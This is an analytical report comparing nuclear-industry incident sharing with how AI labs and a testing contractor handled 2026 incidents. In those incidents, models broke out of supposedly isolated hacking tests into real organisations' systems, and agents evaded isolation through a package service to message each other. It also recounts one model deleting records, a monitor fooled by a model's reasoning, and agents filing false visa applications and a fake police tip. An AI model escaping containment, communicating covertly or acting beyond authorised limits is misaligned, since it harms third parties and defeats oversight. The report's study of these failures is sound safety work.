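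The emergency pumps started automatically. The operators saw the pressurizer filling and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak went on for over two hours, and much of the core was uncovered for long periods. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have survived if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve open. It estimated that the metal casing on 90% of the fuel rods had failed, and that the accident would cost at least $1 billion. Nearly all the radioactive iodine released from the fuel stayed inside the plant.

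Metropolitan Edison, a subsidiary of General Public Utilities, ran the plant. Another subsidiary had been responsible for its design and then handed it over. The parent recognised in early 1977 that it would be better to have one organisation in charge, but did not make the change until after the accident. Nobody was specifically responsible for hearing staff's safety concerns. After an incident in April 1978, a control room operator complained to his superiors about the control room, but the company did nothing.

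A general bulletin from B&W about Davis-Besse might well have been lost at Three Mile Island, where analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports that arrived from other plants. Reports sometimes took several months to reach the right person, and then waited several more for someone in the training department to read them. Operators had one two-hour class a year on what had happened elsewhere. A direct instruction from B&W, the reactor's maker, to leave the pumps running would have had a better chance of getting through, and 13 months was long enough for it to arrive.

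Devanney recounts in *TMI Lessons* that the utility claimed four billion dollars from its regulator, the NRC, for failing to tell it about Davis-Besse, and that the NRC rejected the claim.

### Who reports and who reads

The Kemeny Commission called for a systematic review of operating experience at all nuclear plants and an international network to get the results quickly to those affected. It also wanted every nuclear company to have a separate safety group reporting to senior management. It suggested that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the American utilities had just founded, do at least some of this work.

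INPO runs the exchange that grew out of this, the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network, or SEE-IN. Another industry body, the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, began developing it after the accident, and INPO took over its management in 1981. A programme description in the NRC's files lists the participants as the utilities, the two industry bodies, reactor makers and the engineering firms that design plants. The makers' participation matters because in 1978 the maker had the warning that its customers lacked.

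The exchange works roughly like this:

1. A plant reports an event or equipment failure to INPO.
2. INPO's analysts compare it with reports from American and foreign plants and pick out the few that matter elsewhere.
3. INPO writes up what happened and why, and sends this to all its members.
4. Each plant checks whether it has the same weakness, and changes its equipment, procedures or training if it does.
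5. Reviewers later visit the plant and look at what it did.

The NRC endorsed SEE-IN in 1982 partly because central screening would spare each plant from hiring a large staff to read raw reports from the whole industry. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC had collected vast amounts of operating data but had no systematic way to look for patterns in them.

After the accident, the NRC made each utility responsible for the fourth step by requiring procedures for getting operating experience to its own staff. NRC guidance says that joining INPO's SEE-IN program does not relieve a utility of that duty. The guidance also has inspectors compare a plant's current problems with the warnings it has received, to see whether similar failures keep happening. This is a better check than asking whether someone has signed for a bulletin, and the parent company of several AI labs could use it on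 its subsidiaries.

The NRC also set up its own office to study operating data and put Michelson in charge. When it later planned to divide that office's work among other departments, the NRC (1998) said it still had to collect and evaluate operating experience systematically and tell the industry what it learned. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #9*, a guide for campaigners (Lochbaum, 2013), also traces the industry's attention to operating experience to the accident.

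After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators extended the practice of sharing failures to the rest of the world by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* describes the two main kinds of report the association issues. A Significant Event Report analyses a single event, and members should review its lessons and act on those that apply to them. A Significant Operating Experience Report covers major events or trends and makes recommendations that members are expected to carry out. WANO's peer review teams then judge how well each plant has done so. WANO also supplies training presentations.

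### Pressure and secrecy

INPO has no legal power to shut a plant, so it relies on embarrassment and insurance premiums. Its review teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, typically spend about two weeks at a plant every two years or so. INPO then rates the plant, and the utilities' chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how they compare. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities jointly own, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums. A utility that ignores its peers also risks drawing the attention of the NRC, which can order its plant to shut down.

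INPO does not publish its reviews or the reports it sends through SEE-IN, on the reasoning that engineers will speak more frankly to a visiting colleague if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued to obtain SEE-IN reports that INPO had given to the NRC. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them, because INPO had provided them voluntarily and did not normally release them.

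American plants must separately report certain events to the NRC, which publishes those reports, so nuclear failures are not secret in general. A plant's neighbours can find out that a pump failed, but they can't read what experienced operators thought of the managers responsible. Keeping those assessments private gives engineers a reason to be candid, but it leaves the public dependent on the NRC to notice if the industry is too lenient with one of its members.

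American reactors ran much better afterwards. Their output rose from a little under 60% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s. Nobody can say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules and the utilities improved their training over the same period.

### The corroded reactor head

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through cracks in the lid and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was still holding back the pressure. If the lining had burst, the plant would have lost coolant through a hole in the reactor.

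Davis-Besse had received warnings from elsewhere. In 1988 the NRC had written to all plants about boric acid corrosion. In 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in the same part of its reactor, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors what inspections they had done, and wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect again by the end of the year. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, the FirstEnergy subsidiary that ran Davis-Besse, asked to wait until the plant's next refuelling shutdown. It described its earlier inspections as more thorough than they had been; boric acid deposits had prevented its staff from seeing parts of the lid. The NRC agreed to let the plant run until mid-February.

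In 2006 the company admitted, in a deferred prosecution agreement like the one Cruise later signed, that its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. It paid $28 million, on top of an earlier NRC fine of more than $5 million. Juries later convicted two former employees.

INPO's reviewers visited Davis-Besse regularly while the corrosion was growing but did not find it. They were experienced and had access to the plant, but a peer review lasts two weeks and depends a good deal on what the plant's staff show and tell the reviewers. INPO could circulate the lesson to other plants once the hole was discovered, but it could not make the people at Davis-Besse describe their own inspections honestly.

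In 1977, people knew what had happened at Davis-Besse but failed to tell the other plants. In 2001, the other plants' experience was available at Davis-Besse, but the operator used false reassurances to avoid acting on it. An exchange is a good remedy for a failure to share information, but a weak one when an operator avoids acting on what was shared. Workers finally found the hole while repairing cracks in the lid, because the repair required them to look at the metal.

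### Whether organisations learn from others' failures

The exchange is based on the assumption that hearing about another company's failure helps companies do better. Researchers have tested this in other industries, with mixed results.

The closest match is the railway study by Baum and Dahlin (2007), *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, which analysed the accident costs of the largest American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. A railway relied more on its own experience when its accident rate was close to the level it aspired to. When the rate moved away from that level, the railway learned less from its own accidents and more from those of other railways. If AI labs behave the same way, a lab that is content with its safety record will learn the least from a report of a rival's accident, however good the report is.

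In *Learning From Complexity* (2002), Haunschild and Sullivan studied accidents and incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997. They measured learning as a fall in an airline's later accident and incident rates, after controlling for other influences. Airlines whose past errors had varied causes later had fewer accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan thought that variety made airlines search harder for causes instead of settling for an easy answer such as blaming the pilot. An earlier version of the study, Haunschild's working paper of 2000, found that this held only for specialist airlines. Generalist airlines learned from outside, including the experience of others. A large AI developer with many products looks more like a generalist, but a study of airlines is weak evidence about AI developers.

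According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, Madsen and Desai (2010) examined more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Using logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, they found that organisations with past failures were less likely to fail again. After a year, the organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures and 34% of what they had learned from successes.

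Those are the most striking figures in this research, but they concern an organisation's own failures. Rocket launches are also unusual because their failures are "high profile and hard to conceal", according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). The same researchers found that organisations learn poorly from near misses. When foam damaged the space shuttle Atlantis in 2002, NASA counted the mission as a success and investigated little. A similar piece of foam destroyed Columbia on one of the next flights. B&W's customers might have taken the Davis-Besse incident just as lightly, because it also ended well.

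Kim and Miner's 2007 study of American commercial banks linked the failures and near-failures of other banks to better survival among those that remained. It is hard to be sure how much of this reflects learning, because a wave of bank failures also removes weak competitors and makes regulators stricter.

### A flaw in the method

There is a more general reason for caution about these results. Many such studies use some version of this equation:

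Failure now = *a* + *b* × (successes so far) + *c* × (failures so far) + error

If *c* is negative, organisations with more past failures fail less, which looks like learning. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested the equation on 1,000 sets of random data. Each set contained 1,000 attempts with a constant 1% chance of failure, so there was no learning. The equation still produced a statistically significant effect in about half the sets, whereas a sound test would do so in about 5%.

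This happens because an organisation's count of past successes rises between failures while its count of past failures stays fixed. After the third failure, for example, every attempt succeeds until the fourth failure, which comes when the count of successes is highest for that period. Past successes therefore seem to make failure more likely. Since the real risk never changes, the equation can balance this only if past failures seem to make failure less likely. The running totals also make ordinary significance tests unreliable.

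The paper then examined more than 111,000 American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. On a subset of these, the standard equation appeared to show learning, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data. The paper also tested whether a patient was safer if the previous patient at the same hospital had died within a day. After such a death, the risk was about 0.7 percentage points higher, on a base of about 1%, though the estimate was imprecise. The paper found no direct evidence of learning, but this test covers only the last few operations, so it could miss learning at a hospital that took six months to change its procedures.

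*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the railway, rocket and airline studies among those with similar methods, but does not claim that they are wrong, because each adds its own controls. The rocket study seems the most exposed, since it uses running totals of successes and failures. The airline finding about varied causes is less obviously affected. Reports from others can plausibly help an organisation that is looking for them, but none of this evidence gives a reliable estimate of how many accidents an exchange prevents.

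### What AI labs lack

When American utilities founded INPO, most were regional monopolies. Their customers could not switch to another power company, so a utility lost no business by explaining how its valve had failed. AI labs, by contrast, sell similar products to the same customers and often release new models within weeks of each other. A detailed account of how a model escaped its limits may also reveal how the lab trains and tests its models.

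Competition may matter less than it first appears, though. Many American nuclear plants have sold their electricity in competitive markets since the late 1990s, and the exchange has survived. Perhaps monopoly was important for starting it but less important for sustaining it. But electricity is the same whoever makes it, and a safety lesson rarely helps one plant take business from another. AI products differ from one developer to the next, and a safety lesson is more likely to help one developer win customers from its rivals.

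The utilities also ran reactors that stayed much the same for decades. Those at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island were nearly identical, and an instruction written for one would have worked at the other. An AI lab might replace its model before a rival has finished analysing what went wrong with it. Lessons about test environments and passwords should last longer, since labs can have the same weaknesses in these areas even when their models differ.

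AI labs have nothing quite like INPO's combination of visiting reviewers, a jointly owned insurer and a regulator that can withdraw a licence. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange some safety information, but a lab that ignores what it receives doesn't pay a higher insurance premium. The labs share one of the utilities' motives. Three Mile Island convinced nuclear executives that an accident at the worst plant could close all the others, and a disaster at one AI lab could lead to strict rules for every lab. But the lab's rivals could also gain its customers, whereas a utility in 1979 could not have expected to gain customers from another utility's accident.

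Most of these obstacles are smaller inside a corporate group because the affiliates have a common owner. The parent company can send reviewers from one lab to another, pay a central team to screen the reports and tell affiliates to share their logs, all without waiting for its competitors to agree.

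## Four AI labs and one testing contractor

The exchange that American nuclear utilities set up after Three Mile Island included reactor makers, who could see the same fault at several customers' plants. AI labs have suppliers in a similar position. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests run by the same contractor, Irregular.

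Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. It raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery. It isn't part of any of the labs' corporate groups, so no parent company could order it to report anything. But it ran tests for all four labs, and for a time it was probably the only company that knew they shared a problem.

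### How the models reached real companies

Before AI labs release a new model, they test how well it can hack so that they know what safeguards it needs. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The labs often switch off the safeguards that would block hacking, to measure what the model can do. This is safe only if the model cannot reach real computers.

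Irregular's test environment was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but it was connected. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models were told they had no internet access, and OpenAI (2026) gave a similar account. The models entered real systems by fairly simple means, such as guessing passwords, using login details they found online and, in one case, publishing a malicious software package.

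Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described a test in which Irregular's fictional company happened to share its name with a real one, and the model attacked the real one. The three labs may have run the same exercise, and their models may have attacked the same company. Nobody has said publicly whether they did, and a lab that knew only about its own tests could not have known.

The damage varied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database of real records. Citing unnamed sources, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had changed a company's internal systems. Google said its Gemini model got into three companies' systems and stopped each time, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

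The companies also described the cause differently. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it would make repairs as if it were responsible. In November Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

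### When each lab learned

The dates below come from the companies' own posts where they gave any, and otherwise from their statements to reporters.

| Lab | When its model broke in | When the lab learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April 2026 onwards | 24 July, from its own search | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August or soon after, from its own search | September |
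| OpenAI | Not stated | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | May 2026 | End of July, from Irregular | 18 September |

Meta has said the least. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague", though Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

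Some of the published dates conflict:

- Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, states that the incidents happened in May. That matches Google's account, but Anthropic dates one of its incidents to January and another to April.
- Casar (2026), a member of Congress who wrote to Anthropic about the incidents, places one of them in June. Anthropic's July post dates only the earliest of the three, so both could be right.
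- Lahav said Irregular solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". The break-ins were at least four months apart, so he presumably meant the day Irregular found out.
- The Irish Times links Irregular to the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says that was a separate event.

Irregular does not appear to have published when the fault began or ended. The fault may have lasted from January until at least May, or somebody may have made the same mistake several times. Irregular's other clients would need those dates to know which of their tests to check.

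The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular said in September it had told the developers about the breaches in late July. In Anthropic's case, though, the developer told Irregular. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and began searching its test records for anything similar. It found three incidents the next day and told Irregular on Monday 27 July. Anthropic says neither company had known about the fault before the search. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and Google by the end of the month.

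The labs therefore learned of the fault within about ten days of one another, which is quick for competitors. But the process began only because OpenAI had published an embarrassing failure of its own. The organisations whose systems the models entered waited longer to find out. At least one of Anthropic's victims waited about three months, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing.

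Google decided not to tell the public because its model had not damaged the three companies. It confirmed the break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google made sure the companies knew, and it said it had notified authorities, so the people who most urgently needed the information apparently got it. But other labs could have learned from a model that stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic published a similar case in July, in which its model had also stopped by itself.

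### The search that missed a case

In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found six runs in which Claude had broken into a real system, and grouped these into three incidents. In September it announced a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic said it had used AI agents for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to publish quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, which had also investigated the Hugging Face breach.

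Searching 141,006 runs could not rule out incidents in runs left out of the search. Genentech had a similar problem with the records its vendors held. Casar had asked Anthropic which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether it could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. He was right to ask, because there was a fourth. On 2 September he complained that Anthropic had not fully answered.

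Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, though there may have been milder ones.

Using Claude to judge Claude's behavior also carries some risk. Anthropic tested some new monitors on the old incidents, and one kind missed the booby-trapped package because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that the internet was simulated. That makes METR's independent review valuable. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

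ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that in the January incident, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task. The abort command failed because Anthropic's testing software was set up incorrectly, and the model went on to break into another organisation's machine. If the command had worked and alerted someone, Anthropic might have found the open internet connection six months earlier.

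Anthropic also had to correct its July post. It had described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and said the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and it regretted making such strong claims about what they believed. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July post had not mentioned.

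This supports the Frontier Model Forum's argument that early reports are unreliable about causes. But the July post was useful, because another lab could use it to check its own tests without knowing why Claude behaved as it did. The deleted records are a more serious omission. A company whose data has been deleted needs to know at once, and it is unclear whether Anthropic told the company privately in July.

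### What Irregular owed its clients

Irregular's contracts with the labs do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot say exactly what it had promised. SC Media's October 2026 commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that most such contracts are too narrow because they require the contractor to notify a client only when something goes wrong in that client's own project. It proposes that the contractor notify every client whose tests used a faulty setup, even if the fault was discovered during work for another client.

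To avoid a flood of notices, the duty would cover only serious faults in a setup that the client's tests had actually used. The contractor would tell the client:

- which of its tests were affected, and when they ran;
- which safeguard failed;
- whether there was any contact with outside networks;
- which evidence the contractor has examined and which it has not.

The client could also ask the contractor to check all its past tests for the same faulty setup. That is practical only if the contractor keeps a record of each test, including the version of the environment, the network rules, the permitted targets and the model's safeguards. Otherwise, it has to reconstruct months of work after the fault appears.

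Irregular seems to have notified other clients quickly once Anthropic told it about the fault. It is less clear whether Irregular properly checked its clients' past tests. All four of Anthropic's incidents involved Irregular's environment, yet Anthropic found the January one itself, some time after Irregular started investigating. A list of every test that used the faulty setup should have led to that incident within days. Irregular may not have had such a list, or it may have sent one that Anthropic overlooked.

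Anthropic could have caught the problem without Irregular, because it had the transcripts. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests ended. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He said Anthropic had not answered.

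Anthropic now asks all organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to check that the environment is isolated before each evaluation, tell the model exactly what it may attack, and monitor the model in real time so that they can stop it. These measures would probably have prevented most of the break-ins. But the published list of practices sets no deadline for telling Anthropic about a fault, and it doesn't cover faults that a tester finds while working for another lab. OpenAI said it would review its arrangements with testers and establish clearer processes for notifying it of incidents.

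In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and an obligation to disclose such failures. An obligation that applied only to developers would not have covered Irregular, the company best placed to warn all of them.

### What confidentiality allowed

A contractor can warn one client about a shared fault without revealing anything important about another client. Irregular evidently felt free to give such a warning, since OpenAI wrote that Irregular had told it about related incidents at other labs in the same testing environment.

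Irregular was much more guarded in public. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that he had asked the company whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the company could not give further details. Irregular later said that by then it had already told Google about the Gemini break-ins.

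Irregular probably kept quiet more because Google had chosen not to disclose its incidents than because the investigation was continuing. A testing company that revealed its clients' failures to reporters would soon lose clients. Irregular could have said that others were affected without naming them, but so few labs build models of this kind that reporters would have quickly guessed Google.

The refusal would have been easier to defend if Irregular had also said that every affected client and organisation already knew. Instead, the spokesperson said there were "no current open issues" and declined to explain whether "issues" meant faults in the environment or undisclosed incidents. Until September the public could reasonably believe that only three labs were involved, so a company that had noticed a strange login in May would have had no reason to ask Google about it.

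Irregular also played down the number of incidents. According to The Record, it called the disclosed cases "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single evaluation scenario. But Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. A critic quoted by The Record objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

The critic has the better argument, at least on reporting. The labs' first disclosures covered break-ins at as many as eight organisations, and each needed to know what had happened to its own systems. A single report might have been enough to warn other clients about the open connection, but it would have hidden the differences between the models, some of which stopped once they identified the target as real, while Opus 4.7 carried on.

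### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All four labs belong to the Forum and are party to its voluntary sharing agreement of March 2025.

The Forum's public descriptions of the agreement, including *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* and *FMF Information Sharing*, mention no event that requires a member to share information, no deadline for sharing it and no penalty for withholding it. Sharing was also limited to members, so a contractor such as Irregular could not take part.

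The agreement covers three categories of information:

| Category | The Forum's examples | How it fits the Irregular incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws in AI models | Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), misleading inputs, tampering with training data | Could cover a model's tendency to dismiss evidence that a target is real, but hardly a fault in a contractor's network |
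| Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them | Likely attackers and their methods | Poor fit, because the models were the ones breaking in |
| Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Weapons development, offensive hacking, model autonomy | Covers the ability to break into a company, but not clearly the fact that a model did so |

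Members may use shared information only to make AI safer or more secure. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations, preparing for incidents and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems. These limits protect the company that shares a report, because rivals are not supposed to use it to build a more attractive product. The limits may be hard to enforce, since one permitted use is safety-related model development, and a safer model can also be easier to sell.

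The public descriptions do not explain whether a member may pass information to its parent company or affiliates. This could matter at Google. The Forum lists Google DeepMind as the member, but Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, answered questions about the Gemini break-ins. A warning that DeepMind received through the Forum would have been of limited use if DeepMind could not pass it to her staff.

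The Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) that in the first year members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

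These claims are plausible, but the Forum did not give figures for how much members had shared or describe a specific failure that a warning had prevented. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing a jailbreak would help people use it. The Forum could still publish the number of warnings and how many members acted on them.

### Whether the agreement carried the news

There is no public evidence that the labs used the Forum's agreement to tell each other about the Irregular incidents, and none of the companies' accounts mentions the Forum. Anthropic wrote that it started its search because of OpenAI's public announcement. OpenAI and Google said they heard from Irregular. Anthropic then urged other labs, in a public post, to review their tests.

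Confidential sharing might leave no public trace, so this silence is weak evidence. The dates are slightly better evidence. Anthropic knew about its three incidents on 24 July, and OpenAI dates its own knowledge to Irregular's notice on 29 July. If Anthropic had sent a detailed warning through the Forum during those five days, OpenAI could have asked Irregular about its own tests before Irregular notified it. Anthropic may have had a good reason to wait, since it did not contact Irregular or the affected organisations until 27 July.

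The categories may be part of the explanation. A company that wanted to share could probably fit most of what happened under weaknesses or capabilities of concern, and the agreement would let the recipient use the information to improve its own tests. But a cautious lawyer could as easily conclude that the agreement did not cover a contractor's faulty network or a model's unauthorised behaviour. The Forum argues that voluntary channels are the best place for near misses and early warning signs, yet none of its three categories mentions either.

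Members could settle the matter by adding a category covering models that act outside their authorised limits, including during tests, and faults in the environments meant to contain them. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other AI developers. Including testing contractors would also help, because a contractor that tests several labs' models can recognise a shared fault before any of its clients can.

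## Late notice to governments and other victims in 2026

Irregular's test environment was one of several places from which AI agents reached other people's systems in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website, and took over a disused German wiki. Anthropic's models sent visa applications to the US State Department and a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police.

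The affected organisations were told late partly because the developers had not noticed what their models had done, and partly because they took time to report it once they had. Better monitoring shortens the first delay, but a reporting deadline usually shortens only the second, because the deadline period starts when the developer becomes aware of the event.

| Affected party | Event | Developer noticed | Developer told the affected party | Time to notice | Time to tell |
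|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| German wiki | Spring 2026 | Weeks before 4 September | Not stated; OpenAI confirmed the event publicly on 5 September | Unclear | Unclear |
| US State Department | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September 2026 | 8 October | About 13 months and 4 months | Under two weeks |
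| Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in.

### A warning that stayed inside OpenAI

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills in July with reduced safeguards. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both limits through Artifactory, a service that stores software packages. They left each other messages in it and made it send requests to the internet for them. From 11 July, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test.

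Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI flagged odd activity involving Artifactory credentials. Investigators connected this to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public. For five days after its announcement, Hugging Face was dealing with an unknown attacker while OpenAI held records of the agents' reasoning.

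A one-day delay in giving notice is short, but OpenAI had earlier missed a chance to prevent the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI's security staff opened an incident the next day, rebuilt the service and let the hacking tests resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Agents had set up a new board by 8 July.

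If the team's observation had reached those leaders, they would have had a good reason to keep the tests switched off. OpenAI did tell JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, by 8 July about a flaw the agents had exploited. Software companies have long had a routine for reporting bugs to a product's maker, but OpenAI apparently had no comparable routine for reporting that its agents were talking to each other.

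### An email to a public mailbox

The fullest timeline of the Medicare break-in comes from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* goes through them day by day.

An OpenAI agent with fewer safeguards than the public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It broke in and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

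OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at 2:42 a.m. in Australia, using an address the agency keeps for security tip-offs from the public. It reported that an OpenAI model had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password, read internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

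The email's contents were reasonable, but OpenAI chose a poor address for it, and nobody at Services Australia saw it for about 36 hours. OpenAI may have been following its usual procedure, because its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lists an organisation's security email address among its preferred ways to report a flaw. That works well when a researcher has found a flaw, but OpenAI's agent had already used this one to break into a government server, and somebody senior needed to know quickly.

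OpenAI also had better contacts in the Australian government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman in September, about a week before the government was formally informed. It is not clear whether Altman knew about the break-in then.

The Australian government then caused further delays. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. The national AI Safety Institute learned of it the same day, after an adviser in the responsible minister's office pointed out that "we will get asked when they were advised".

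Officials were also nervous about publicity. Garrett McDonald, the head of information security at Services Australia, wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. An affected party can have good reasons for wanting this, such as needing time to repair a flaw. But other organisations running similar software would have to wait longer for a warning.

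### Eighteen thousand posts on a German wiki

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents passed messages to each other for two months on a dormant German-language wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, they wrote about 18,000 posts, which outside researchers found.

OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, a day after Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* summarises the Reuters report, which said the leaders had hidden the episode while handling the fallout from Hugging Face. A spokesperson said OpenAI's legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

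OpenAI said it had not regarded the wiki activity as a security incident because it resembled behaviour already described in the company's research, whereas the Hugging Face attack plainly harmed another company's security. The distinction is real, and nobody has shown that the agents stole anything from the wiki. But OpenAI was classifying the event by what it meant to its own researchers. A website's owner would want to know that a company's agents had filled the site with thousands of messages, even if the company had seen such behaviour before.

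OpenAI later sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki. The Commission would not disclose the date, so outsiders can't tell whether the report was prompt.

Other cases besides the wiki also reached the public through someone else. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. In early September, OpenAI was still notifying parties whom its models had affected less significantly, according to SiliconANGLE.

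### Visa applications and a false tip

After searching for break-ins, Anthropic looked for milder cases, including in tests where it had deliberately given Claude internet access. In some of these tests, Claude was meant to visit a real website but did something there that Anthropic had not intended.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Anthropic's models filed 20 visa applications in total. The State Department processed none of them because all were incomplete.

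Accounts of the dates differ slightly. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who dated 19 applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. Hoefer mentions only May and August, which readers could easily assume were in the same year. If the official is right, the State Department had held false applications for more than a year before anyone noticed where they came from.

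The Philadelphia case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one of the pages was a police site asking for information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

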